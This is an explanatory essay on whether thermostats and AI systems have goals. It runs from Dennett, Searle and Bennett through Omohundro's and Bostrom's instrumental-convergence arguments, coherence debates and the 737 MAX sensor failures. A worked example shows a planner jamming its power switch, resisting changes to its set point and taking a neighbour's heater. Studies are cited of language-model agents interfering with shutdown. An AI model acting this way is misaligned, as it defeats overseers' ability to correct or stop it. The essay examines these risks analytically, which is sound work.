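- An ear lets them tell it that they are cold.
- Some facts about geography let it conclude that it is probably in a cold place if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December.
- It can choose the fuel for the boiler and buy it from the cheapest and most reliable dealer.
- It can check the weather stripping around the doors and windows.

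Each addition gives the thermostat's inner states more causes or more effects, and any interpretation has to fit all of them. One state used to occur only when the sensor reading was low. Now it also occurs when people shiver, follows from facts about Canadian winters, and leads the thermostat to order fuel and check the gaps around the door. This state can still be interpreted as "the room is cold", but no longer as "the water is low", which fitted the simple device just as well.

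Dennett adopts McCarthy's comparison between interpreting a device and breaking a cipher. A very short message may have several readings, but a long one almost never has two unrelated ones. For Dennett, we say that a device has beliefs about heat and about the room it is in when practically only one interpretation is left, though others always remain possible in principle.

If we moved the enriched thermostat to a water tank, it would detect the move and change state in response, whereas the simple one would carry on as before. Dennett thinks people are at the far end of the same scale. We have so many connections with our surroundings that only an almost perfect copy of the Earth could replace them without our noticing.

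He sees a difference of degree because there is no single step at which a system starts to represent the world. A simple thermostat's states constrain what the world outside must be like only slightly, a household robot's constrain it more, and ours constrain it a great deal. He does not think this makes people much like thermostats. Adding ten per cent more inputs or actions can make a design many times more complicated, so understanding how a simple system is organised internally tells us very little about how a complex one is organised.

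Dennett's subject is what the thermostat's states are about, but the enrichments also widen the range of means it can use. A device that buys fuel acts to keep its own heating going, which the simple loop cannot do. This brings it some way toward having a goal in the instrumental sense. As with Ashby's homeostat, how far depends on whether the device can find means that its designers did not list.

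### A man inside the machine

Searle would say that none of these improvements gives the thermostat beliefs, as long as a program connects its senses to its actions. His reason is the Chinese room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. People outside pass him stories and questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he produces answers as good as a native speaker's. He does what a computer does when it runs a program, and he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

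AI researchers suggested to Searle that a computer might understand if it controlled a robot that could see and move. Searle answered by imagining the man inside the robot. Some of the symbols the man receives come from a camera, and some that he sends out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this. In the enriched thermostat, the man would receive symbols when people shivered and send out symbols that ordered oil, without knowing that heat was involved.

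The argument shows that the man has no beliefs about heat, but leaves open whether the whole device has any. Searle replied to this sort of objection that the man could memorise all the rules, so that the system contains nothing outside him, and still not understand Chinese. McCarthy, in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, compared this man to Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out in his head to Dr. Jekyll, who may understand Chinese even if Hyde doesn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, people who do not tie understanding to consciousness can instead hold that a sophisticated robot might have beliefs and desires without understanding any language.

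The Chinese room argument can't rule out beliefs in a simple thermostat, because the argument is about running programs and a strip of metal that bends in the cold doesn't run one. Searle also allows that some machines can think, since he regards us as machines, and he leaves open whether something made of different materials could have the causal powers of a brain. For the thermostat on the wall, he relies on our already knowing that it has no beliefs.

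### Bennett's unity condition

Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher who placed himself in Dennett's camp, wanted a reason for excluding the thermostat that didn't depend on what it was made of. He proposed one in 1976 and developed it most fully in a later paper, *Folk-Psychological Explanations*. There he asks why we should ever explain behaviour by beliefs and desires when chemical explanations are deeper and more precise. One answer is that we often don't know the chemistry, but he thought this would be a poor justification if it were the only one.

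His own answer is the unity condition, which says that we are entitled to explain a system's behaviour by what it believes and wants only if that explanation groups together cases that no single mechanism groups together. An animal may go after rabbits because of a smell, a sound or something it sees, and it may run, dig, swim or keep still. The cues have no physical feature in common, but each is evidence that the animal can do something to get food, and each movement is likely to get it. Someone who describes only the separate mechanisms will miss this, and won't be able to predict that the animal will go after the rabbit somehow.

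The thermostat fails Bennett's test because a single mechanism explains everything it does. We could say that it tries to keep the room close to 68 °F, but we could also say that its switch closes at 66 °F and opens at 70 °F, which covers the same cases without mentioning a goal. Bennett holds that the intentional account is false whenever such an alternative exists, however stimulating philosophers may find it. It is false even when the speaker has never looked inside a thermostat, because the test is whether there is a single mechanism, not whether we know of it. McCarthy's child with the candle would therefore be saying something useful but false.

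Bennett supports this with the example of a chameleon that catches flies with its tongue. The chameleon seems to want the fly, but if we found that one simple mechanism linked the fly's position to the tongue's movement, he expects thoughtful people would respond, "Oh, so that's all it was!" Another philosopher, Christopher Peacocke, objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies might still want them. Bennett replied that if the creature makes one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus, few people will feel sure that it wants flies. If many different kinds of cue can lead to the same movement, the creature passes his test anyway.

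On that reply, only some improvements to the thermostat help it qualify as having beliefs and desires. Bennett counts inputs that differ only in the values of a few parameters as one kind, so a dial for changing the set point doesn't help, and neither does a heater with many levels of output. Integral action doesn't help either, because one equation still covers everything the controller does. The eye, the ear and the facts about Winnipeg do help, even if the device can only turn on the boiler, because a low reading, a shivering child and a December date are physically different kinds of evidence of cold. Buying fuel and checking the weather stripping help further, provided that different information leads to each, since a device with a single kind of input would have no basis for choosing between them.

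Passing is a matter of degree. Behaviour that depends on thousands of mechanisms passes easily, while behaviour that depends on only a handful gets the verdict "permissible but not very good". Bennett gave no general rule for counting mechanisms. A computer that controlled the enriched thermostat might look like one mechanism running one program. He would presumably answer that the program combines many separate links between inputs and actions, as he thought human reason must, and that these links can share hardware. Since 2018, researchers have tried to make such comparisons numerically.

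Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, applies the condition to Dennett. He thinks Dennett comes close to accepting it, because Dennett agrees that a very simple mechanical explanation counts against a fancy intentional one. But Dennett never turned this into a rule, so his account still counts thermostats as having beliefs. Bennett also recommends dropping the word "stance", because it makes Dennett sound like less of a realist about beliefs than he is.

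Even so, Bennett distinguishes thermostats from gadgets such as vending machines. A thermostat at least has the bare structure of pursuing a goal by doing whatever it "thinks" will work. A vending machine lacks that structure because it does nothing to get coins into itself.

### When the thermostat is wrong

Beliefs can be false, and Bennett argues that a system of beliefs and desires in which nothing ever counted as an error would be worthless. His example is an animal that snaps at flies and sometimes catches a windblown piece of bark. We could say that it wrongly believes the bark is a fly, or that it rightly believes it is catching something small and dark.

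We face the same choice with the thermostat beside the hot oven. Either it wrongly believes that the house is warm, or it rightly believes that its sensor is warm. Bennett suggests looking at what else the animal does. If it eats flies in other circumstances and passes up every other chance to eat bark, we have a reason to say that it was trying to catch the fly. The simple thermostat does nothing else that could help us decide. The enriched one might see people shivering in the study, turn on the boiler despite the warm reading and treat its thermometer as unreliable. We would then have good reason to say that its earlier belief was about the house and was mistaken.

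Dennett preferred to settle such cases by asking what a system is for. Bennett discusses Dennett's example of a vending machine that accepts both American quarters and Panamanian quarter-balboas. In the United States, accepting a balboa is a mistake, but after the machine has been used in Panama for years, accepting a quarter is the mistake. Dennett says the difference depends on what the machine's owners want, and that natural selection fixes the content of our own beliefs in a similar way. Bennett thinks this proves little about animals, because a vending machine is so simple that we don't need the idea of error, while an animal's behaviour is rich enough to show what it is mistaken about.

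### Designed, evolved or learned

Bennett later decided unity was not sufficient. Joe might hate forty cities for forty different reasons, and by coincidence these might be exactly the cities he knows whose governments use a ward system. The pattern would be real, but it wouldn't explain why he hates Detroit or help us predict how he will feel about the next city with wards. Similarly, Bennett argues, a creature might contain many mechanisms that happen to get it food. To explain its behaviour by a desire for food, we need a reason to expect that it will get food in other ways too.

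He accepts three such reasons. Evolution may have preserved the mechanisms because they get food, a designer may have included them for that purpose, or the animal may be able to learn which actions get food. The enriched thermostat meets this requirement if its engineers chose its parts to keep the room warm.

Fred Dretske, an American philosopher, set a stricter standard in the 1980s. He agreed that an inner state must carry information about the world and cause behaviour, but he thought that in a believer the state must cause the behaviour because it carries that information. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools until it closes a switch, so its bend both indicates the temperature and turns on the heat. But the strip closes the switch because of its shape, and would do so even if somebody had bent it with a screwdriver. The fact that its bend indicates the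 temperature explains only why an engineer who knew this put the strip there, so on Dretske's view the thermostat has no reasons of its own.

Learning can produce the missing connection. If pressing a lever gets a rat food only when a light is on, a brain state that indicates the light will come to control the pressing. The state gains this control because of what it indicates, without anyone having to know this and wire the connection in.

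We could build a thermostat that learns in a similar way. It would have sensors for light, noise, humidity and temperature, and would start by running the boiler at random. People in the room would press a button whenever the heating made them more comfortable, and each press would strengthen the links between the boiler and the sensor readings that preceded it. Eventually the temperature sensor would control the boiler because of what it indicates. Ashby's second loop was a step in this direction, since it tried out connections and kept one that worked. A critic in Jonas's tradition could still object that somebody built the learning rule and chose what would be rewarded.

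Dretske's standard also has the odd consequence that if a factory copied the trained thermostat's connections into a new one, the new one wouldn't have the first one's beliefs. Both would behave in exactly the same way from then on, but only the first would have acquired its connections by learning. Bennett looks instead at how a system does and would behave in different circumstances, and uses its history only as a reason to expect the pattern to continue. He reports that Dennett argued at length against Dretske for basing beliefs on learning instead of evolution, but Bennett thinks either is enough.

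### Five verdicts on two thermostats

Only Dennett discussed the enriched thermostat, but the positions of the other four imply answers about it.

| | Simple thermostat | Enriched thermostat | What decides the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy | Has three possible beliefs and one goal, though it is of little use to say so | Has many more, and it is more useful to say so | Whether the ascription gives the same information as it would about a person |
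| Searle | Has none | Has none if it only runs a program | Whether it has causal powers like those of a brain |
| Dennett | Has beliefs in a minimal sense | Has beliefs about heat and this room | How well the intentional stance predicts it |
| Bennett | Has none, because one mechanism explains it | Has some, to a degree | Whether beliefs and desires unify what no single mechanism does |
| Dretske | Has none, because an engineer gave the sensor its job | Has beliefs only where learning gave a state its job | Whether a state does its work because of what it indicates |

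McCarthy and Bennett's disagreement about the simple thermostat is partly about words. They agree on how it works and that we gain little by saying it has beliefs, but they disagree about whether a description that adds so little can be true. Bennett has the stronger position, at least for someone who wants to know which systems we need to describe this way.

Dennett, Searle and Dretske disagree in a different way about the enriched thermostat. Searle and Dretske could accept every prediction Dennett makes about it, including which dealer it will telephone when the oil runs low. But because of how it works inside, Searle would deny that it wants the oil, and Dretske would ask how it came to be wired that way before deciding whether it does.

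## 2008 to 2021: what arguments about AI risk mean by a goal

Dennett's enriched thermostat buys its own fuel because its designers built it to. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a sufficiently capable AI system would find means like this on its own, including some its designers would never have allowed. He warned that a system with a harmless goal can therefore still do harm. His argument relies on goals in the instrumental sense.

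### A robot built to play chess

In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) describes a robot that plays chess. It can't play once it is unplugged, so being unplugged ranks very low by its own standard, and it will try to stop people from doing it. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and take other people's resources, because space, time, energy and matter are useful for almost any goal, chess included. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" and expects them in any advanced system unless its designers explicitly counteract them.

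Such a system would also protect its goal. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books but could be changed, by a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion, into one that wants to burn them. Judged by its current goal, that change would be a disaster, so the agent has a reason to prevent it. Designers might try to restrict a system, for instance by denying it access to its own code, but he expects a capable system to look for ways around the restriction. It might build a second machine to run the computations it cannot run itself.

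In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) generalized this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because these would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. His list covers staying in operation, keeping one's present final goals, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People with very different ambitions file tax returns because trouble with the tax office would interfere with most of those ambitions, not because they have a drive to file.

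Even a modest goal might not limit the resources an agent uses. Bostrom's example is an agent that has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them again and again, since each count makes it slightly more certain that it succeeded. If the agent loses nothing by checking and has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop.

The argument assumes a good deal about a system:

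- It has a goal that concerns outcomes in the world, at least some of them in the future.
- It can predict how those outcomes depend on its actions, and on whether it is still running.
- It has some action available that would keep it running or bring it more resources.
- It chooses by comparing the predicted outcomes, and the gain is worth more to it than the cost.

Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. He adds that it doesn't matter whether engineers build the system from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. That is reasonable for systems that fit the definition, but his argument gives no reason to think that everything people build from neural networks will fit it.

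### The planner and the power switch

When it is 5 °C outside, the loop in the heated room keeps the temperature at 18.5 °C by supplying 1.35 degrees of heating per hour. Suppose the householder is going away and reaches for the power switch. The loop measures only the room temperature, T, and her hand on the switch does not change T. Its output, 0.9(20 − T), therefore stays at 1.35 degrees per hour until she cuts the power.

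Now put a planner in charge of the same heater. It uses the same heating rule, but it can also do other things around the house. Before acting, it predicts the temperature at which the room will settle under each option, and it picks the option with the lowest squared error plus any cost of the action itself. If the planner stays on, the room settles 1.5 degrees short of 20 °C, which counts as 2.25. If the householder switches it off, the room falls to 5 °C, which counts as 225. The planner estimates a 50% chance that she will, and it could jam the switch at a cost of 10. The two options come to

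leave the switch alone: 0.5 × 2.25 + 0.5 × 225 = 113.6

jam the switch: 2.25 + 10 = 12.25

so the planner jams the switch. It places no value on its own survival. Its only reason is the temperature of the room, and any chance of a switch-off above about 4.5% would be reason enough.

Planners with other set points do the same. One set to 15 °C compares 50.5 with 11, and one set to 25 °C compares 202 with 14. Their different final goals lead to the same intermediate goal, which is convergence on a small scale. But a planner set to 5 °C has no reason to touch the switch, because the room will reach 5 °C anyway. Bostrom's thesis allows for such exceptions because it covers a wide range of goals, but not all.

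The same arithmetic applies to acquiring resources. When it is −5 °C outside, a heater that can give at most 2 degrees per hour leaves the room at 15 °C, a squared error of 25. With a second heater from next door, the room would settle at 17.5 °C, a squared error of 6.25. The planner's calculation leaves out how cold the neighbour gets, so it takes the neighbour's heater if doing so adds a penalty of less than 18.75.

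The same argument applies to the dial. If the householder turns the setting down to 15 °C on the mild day, the room will settle at 14 °C. That is a squared error of 36 against the planner's present target of 20 °C, so the planner has a reason to stop her from turning the dial. The loop, by contrast, works toward whatever temperature the dial is set to.

The planner has a prediction of what the room will be like if the controller is off, an action that affects whether it is off, and a rule for choosing between the two outcomes. The loop has none of these. A higher gain or integral action would help it hold the temperature but would not make it any more likely to jam the switch.

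Small changes to the planner also remove its reason to jam the switch.

| Change to the planner | Leave the switch alone | Jam the switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 113.6 | 12.25 |
| It looks only one hour ahead | 5.0 | 12.25 |
| Its predictions leave out the switch | 2.25 | 12.25 |
| It counts error only while it is running | 1.1 | 12.25 |
| An identical controller would take over | 2.25 | 12.25 |

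A planner that looks at most an hour ahead leaves the switch alone, because the room cools only to 17.2 °C after an hour without heating. One that looks more than about two and three-quarter hours ahead jams the switch. This is why Bostrom specifies a goal that extends some way into the future. A planner that counts error only while it is running would even gain from being switched off, because it would stop accumulating error. The last row reflects another of Bostrom's qualifications, that software able to make exact copies of itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as something with the same goal remains.

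These changes have drawbacks as ways to make a planner safe. A controller that plans only one hour ahead cannot start warming the pipes in the afternoon before a night of hard frost. And a planner that learns about the house from experience may learn about the switch even though nobody put the switch in its model.

It is still unclear how wide a range of goals Bostrom's thesis covers. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine the thesis, supposing that an agent's desires were picked at random. He found that rationality would then bias the agent toward keeping its present desires and toward choices that leave it more options later, but not toward the other items on Bostrom's list. He concluded that this gives Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weak support at best. However, people do not pick a machine's goals at random, and for a goal like keeping a room warm, the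 reason to stay on is clear from the arithmetic.

### Whether consistent behaviour implies a goal

Omohundro also argued that an advanced system would come to have a definite goal. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, burning fuel only to return to where she started. According to a theorem from economics, an agent is safe from such losses only if it behaves as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Omohundro expected that a system able to inspect and rewrite itself would remove its inconsistencies until it behaved this way.

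Many readers took from this a shorter argument that a very capable AI will not make mistakes that others can exploit, so it will maximise a utility function, and will therefore be dangerous. In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that the middle step is empty, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. As AI Impacts also explains in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, whatever an agent does, we can write down a utility function that ranks exactly that history above every other.

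For the heated room, we can write a function that gives a score of 1 to any history in which the heating always equals 0.9(20 − T) while the power is on and the controller does nothing else, and 0 to every other history. The thermostat always gets the highest possible score. A thermostat with its wires reversed, or a robot that only twitches, also gets the highest score if we write the function to fit its behavior. Kalman's test was easy to pass, but he restricted the form of the cost function enough for a few controllers to fail. Without any restriction, every system passes, so we learn nothing about a system from its passing.

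The driver who goes round in circles can't be faulted either, because she may prefer histories in which she visits Memphis, New York and Chicago in turn, which would make the trips worth the fuel. Most importantly, we can't infer how a system will treat its power switch from the fact that it maximises some utility function. For example, jamming the switch would lower the thermostat's score from 1 to 0 under the utility function that fits its behaviour.

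Ronny Fernandez replied in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* that Shah's argument is technically sound but misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One way to restore a connection is to let the utility function depend only on the state of the world, not on the history or the agent's actions. The driver is then wasting fuel, because each circuit leaves her where she began. Shah accepted that the case for danger is much stronger for systems with such preferences, but argued that the theorem gives no reason to expect them, so somebody has to provide one.

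Some defenders of the original argument find that reason in how developers train AI. Developers reward systems for results, and a system that runs in circles gets poor results, so training favours systems that act as if outcomes mattered to them. This is a good reason, and Shah thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems. But the argument now rests on an empirical claim about what engineers do, and no longer follows from rationality alone.

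Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, calls a system goal-directed if it consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. She argues that coherence creates pressure towards such behaviour, though it does not logically require it.

Two thermostats can illustrate the pressure and its limits. Suppose a heater runs whenever the room is below 22 °C and an air conditioner runs whenever it is above 20 °C. At 21 °C both run, and each undoes the other's work. Anyone who wants a comfortable room and a small electricity bill will reset one of them, and the pair will then behave much more like a single system with a single aim. But the pressure comes from the person who pays the bill. The two loops could work against each other for years, because they have no standard of their own by which this is a loss. A planner that already counted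 electricity as a cost could find the conflict and end it by itself, so Grace's force seems to act mainly on systems that already have some preferences about outcomes.

Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe perfectly. One works out its moves from the rules by considering what could happen next, while the other looks up each position in a huge table of moves. In ordinary play nobody could tell them apart. But if the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly, while the second loses to almost anybody. On Shah's account, we say that the first program was trying to win because that description correctly predicts what it does in new circumstances.

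Shah points out that the worry about switches is a prediction of this sort, about what a system would do in the unfamiliar situation where someone tries to turn it off. Treating a room at 20 °C as the thermostat's goal predicts its behaviour well when a window opens or the weather changes, but badly when the householder reaches for the switch or an oven warms the sensor, because a system that really pursued a warm room would act to counter either. In those last two cases the thermostat resembles the table of moves.

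He also warns that people often say something "is pursuing a goal" only because they do not yet understand it. If that is our only reason for saying so about an advanced AI, he argues, we should be very uncertain about what the AI would do in an extreme situation, rather than confident that it would seize power.

### Definitions that look inside the system

The two tic-tac-toe programs differ in how they choose a move, and some researchers have defined goals by this inner process. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents.

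By this definition the thermostat is not an optimiser. Its set point might count as an explicit objective, but the controller calculates a single value of u from each reading without comparing it with alternatives. An engineer may have chosen the gain of 0.9 by minimising a cost function, but in that case the engineer did the search. Ashby's homeostat did search, but it tested each arrangement on its physical needles instead of internally. Some modern building controllers clearly qualify. They use a model of the building to compare several heating schedules for the day ahead, then carry out the best one. They can vary only the heating, so, like the homeostat, they would not stop anyone from switching them off.

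Richard Ngo, in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), calls Hubinger's definition a promising start but finds two problems with it. It is unclear what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. The definition also doesn't distinguish a planner, such as a person, from a procedure that improves something by small local steps, such as the gradient descent used to train neural networks. He thinks Dennett's intentional stance works on familiar artefacts because we already know what goals they are likely to have, but is less useful for a huge neural network, about which we have no such knowledge.

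Ngo instead proposes six traits, each a matter of degree. He applies them to a calculator, which probably has none, and to a satellite navigator, which is consequentialist to a limited extent because it sends drivers around traffic jams. He does not offer them as a complete account of agency. Here is roughly how they apply to the heated room.

| Trait | What it involves | The loop | The planner |
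|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understanding that it is part of the world and affects it | None | A little, since it predicts the effect of its own switch-off |
| Planning | Considering many possible courses of action, including long ones | None | A little, since it considers a few short ones |
| Consequentialism | Choosing by the value of the outcomes | None | Yes |
| Scale | Taking account of effects far away and far ahead | None | One house, a few days |
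| Coherence | Being united behind the plan it judges best | Has no plan | Yes |
| Flexibility | Changing its plans as circumstances change | Changes the heating, but has no plan | Yes, if it recalculates |

The thermostat is therefore closer to the calculator than to the navigator. It responds to cold somewhat as the navigator responds to traffic, but it does so without predicting anything, while the navigator predicts how long each route will take.

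The planner scores low on several traits and still jams the switch. This suggests that a system needs rather little agency to resist being switched off, but much more to resist in a way people cannot overcome. A householder can still cut the planner's power at the fuse box, so the example does not refute Ngo, who is concerned with systems that could take power from humanity as a whole.

Ngo also distinguishes a system's design objective, which is what people select or design it to do well, from the system's own goals. Keeping a room warm is a thermostat's design objective. This distinction is close to Jonas's between serving a purpose and having one, but Ngo bases his on the system's reasoning and doesn't mention life or need. The content of a goal also matters, because a system with all six traits might never seek power if its goal were to remain subordinate to people.

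He doubts that intelligence automatically brings these traits. A system trained only to answer questions might answer some that no human can and still have none of the six traits. But training in rich, open-ended environments rewards long-term planning, and companies will want systems that can work out for themselves how to do a broad task. A thermostat faces no such pressure, because it only has to improve its response to one number.

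### A wider class of systems

Alex Flint took a different approach in *The ground of optimization* (2020). He defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve toward a small set of target configurations from any point in a much larger set, even when disturbed along the way. One of his examples is a team of builders shut in a chamber with materials and a blueprint for a house. If someone takes down a wall during the night, the builders put it back up and still finish the house. Another is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414.

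The heated and unheated rooms both easily fit Flint's definition of an optimising system. Flint also includes a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley. Such cases caused Nagel much trouble, but they are not a problem for Flint because he treats goal-directed agents as only a subset of optimising systems. A tree is an optimising system but not a goal-directed agent, while a robot with the goal of moving a ball to a certain place is both.

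He then describes three ways in which optimising systems vary, which separate the thermostat from the marble quite well. The first is retargetability, or how small a change can give the system a new target. Turning the dial is enough for the heated room, whereas making the marble settle elsewhere requires reshaping the bowl. The second is how clearly the system divides into a part that optimises and a part that it acts on. The controller and heater act on the air, but there is no clear division between the marble and the bowl. The third is robustness, or how many kinds of disturbance the system can withstand. The heated room recovers from an open door, but not from a cut wire.

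Robustness gives another way to describe the switch. Flint imagines adding a robot to the valley, with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom. If a barrier blocks the slope, gravity alone leaves the ball stuck behind it, while the robot lifts the ball over. The planner similarly keeps the room warm despite one more kind of disturbance, the householder's attempt to switch it off. On this view there is no sharp boundary between the thermostat and the planner, because they differ only in the range of disturbances they can withstand. This accurately describes what happens to the room but leaves out the planner's prediction, which is the reason to expect that it would also deal with untested obstacles.

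### A faulty sensor on the 737 MAX

A machine can do serious harm without having a goal in the instrumental sense. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had a program called MCAS that moved the tail to push the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep. Like a thermostat, MCAS was part of a control loop. It relied on one angle sensor at a time, although the plane had two. The sensor in use gave false readings on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

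According to the final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019), the sensor on the Lion Air plane read about 21 degrees too high. The pilots repeatedly raised the nose, and each time MCAS pushed it back down. MCAS made no predictions about the pilots and had no way to keep itself running, though in the cockpit it could easily have seemed determined to defeat them. On the plane's previous flight, according to the same report, the crew met the same fault, cut the power to the motor that moved the tail, and landed safely.

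A loop with a failed sensor is still a loop if the reading keeps changing with the quantity it measures. On the Lion Air plane, the reading was 21 degrees too high but still rose and fell with the real angle, so the loop stayed closed. In the heated room, a thermometer that reads 10 degrees too low has the same effect as turning the dial up to 30 °C, and the loop holds the room at 27.5 °C. Ethiopia's accident investigators reported that the left sensor on the Ethiopian plane jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one showed about 15. The left reading then stayed near 74.5 for most of the flight, however far the nose dropped, so the loop was open. A thermometer stuck at 15 °C would make the heater supply 4.5 degrees per hour regardless of the room's temperature, and the room would warm toward 50 °C.

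Regulators grounded the planes after the second crash, and Boeing rewrote the program to compare both sensors. Nothing in MCAS opposed the people correcting it. The reasons for language-model agents' behaviour are harder to establish. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reported that, in tests, some agents interfered with a shutdown mechanism in order to finish a task. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) attributed this mainly to unclear instructions about what took priority.

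## 2018 to 2025: measures that compare a mechanical with a goal-based description

Bennett held that explaining behaviour by a goal is worthwhile when the goal groups together many separate mechanisms, but he gave no rule for counting the mechanisms. Since 2018, several teams of AI researchers have tried to use probabilities instead of counting. They calculate how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour, usually citing Dennett's intentional stance, and some compare this with how well a mechanical rule predicts the same behaviour.

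### Rules against goals

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) consider a system that receives inputs and produces outputs one step at a time. We can describe it as a device by giving a rule that links its outputs to what has happened so far, or as an agent by naming a goal and assuming that the system does whatever best serves that goal, perhaps with occasional mistakes. Every system can be described both ways, so the question is which description better predicts its behaviour.

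An observer starts with a list of possible rules and a list of possible goals, and gives each item a weight, so that the weights in each list add up to one. Each rule assigns some probability to the behaviour that the observer then sees. Call the weighted average of these probabilities M_d, and the corresponding average for the goals M_g. If the observer thought the two kinds of description equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

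P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The formula penalises a description for being too flexible. A description with a long list of rules can fit almost any behaviour, but each rule has a small weight, so the one that fits adds little to the average.

A simple example is a thermostat that has only two readings, cold and warm, and never makes mistakes. It can turn the heater on or off at each reading, which makes four possible rules, and the observer gives each a weight of 1/4. The observer also considers two goals, keeping the room comfortable and saving electricity. The thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. One of the four rules and one of the two goals fit this behaviour, so the probability of "agent" is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or 0.67.

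With n readings there are 2^n possible rules, and only one remains once the observer has seen the response to every reading. If one of the two goals also fits those responses, the probability of the goal-based description is 0.5/(0.5 + 2^−n).

| Number of readings | Possible rules | P(agent) if one of two goals fits | P(agent) if one of four goals fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
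| 3 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.998 | 0.996 |

The result for the thermostat with two readings depends on which goals the observer lists. Suppose the observer adds two more, making the room as hot as possible and making it as uncomfortable as possible. Each of the four rules then has a goal that predicts exactly the same behaviour, so nothing the thermostat does can favour one description over the other, and the probability of "agent" stays at 0.5. Shah's objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function is a more general version of this problem, because an observer who allows every utility function has a goal to match every rule. If the observer had instead left out comfort and considered only saving electricity and maximum heat, the thermostat's behaviour would have matched neither goal, and the probability of "agent" would be zero.

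### A triangle among balloons

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They considered four goals, one for each balloon, and about 280 trillion rules. Each rule determined the triangle's next move from its last move and what was in front of it (a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons). This gives 24 situations, with four possible moves in each. They chose the triangle's path themselves and then calculated the probability that the triangle was an agent.

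| Path | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Below 1 in 100 million |
| Turns each time it meets a wall | Below 1 in 10 million |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 0.999 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 0.99999 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 0.08 |

The triangle's roundabout trip to the blue balloon gave stronger evidence of a goal than its direct trip to the magenta one. A simple rule could account for the direct trip fairly well, but it was unlikely to get the triangle to the blue balloon, which was hard to reach.

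In another test, the triangle set off toward one balloon and then changed course for another. When the list included only agents that keep a single goal, the rules predicted this path far better than the goals did. Orseau and colleagues then changed only the observer's assumptions about agents, allowing the goal to change occasionally, and the same path was almost certain to be classified as an agent's.

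The result for walls also depends on the list of goals. Orseau and colleagues concede that someone might be tempted to say the triangle "wants to avoid walls", but think the temptation goes away once we notice the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". Their view is reasonable and much like Bennett's verdict on the chameleon. But avoiding walls was not one of the four goals, so the calculation never compared it with the rule.

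### Why the thermostat is on the borderline

Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on a "knife edge", although they did not run their test on one. We can describe it as a device that starts heating whenever the temperature is below the setting, or as an agent that makes sure the temperature is close to the setting, and neither description is much simpler than the other.

The table for the noiseless thermostat seems to contradict this, because it makes a thermostat with ten readings almost certainly an agent, but that result depends on counting all 1,024 rules. Most of them are absurd, such as turning the heater on at 14 °C and 17 °C but off at 15 °C and 16 °C. An observer who knows anything about thermostats would list only rules that turn the heater on below some reading. With ten readings there are 11 of these, counting "always on" and "always off", and the probability drops to 0.85.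 If the observer also lists one goal for each of the 11 possible settings, the probability falls to exactly 0.5. The thermostat is then on the borderline because choosing its rule and choosing its goal both mean picking a number on the dial.

A falling stone is easier to classify. Saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are the simpler description. The policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is at the other extreme. It picks a good move from the position on the board without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. By this test the network looks very much like an agent, although it only reacts to its input. Shah's tic-tac-toe program, which looks up its moves in a table, would pass for the same reason,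 even though it loses when somebody reverses the rules. The test therefore measures how concisely a goal describes a system, but not whether the system can find new ways to reach that goal.

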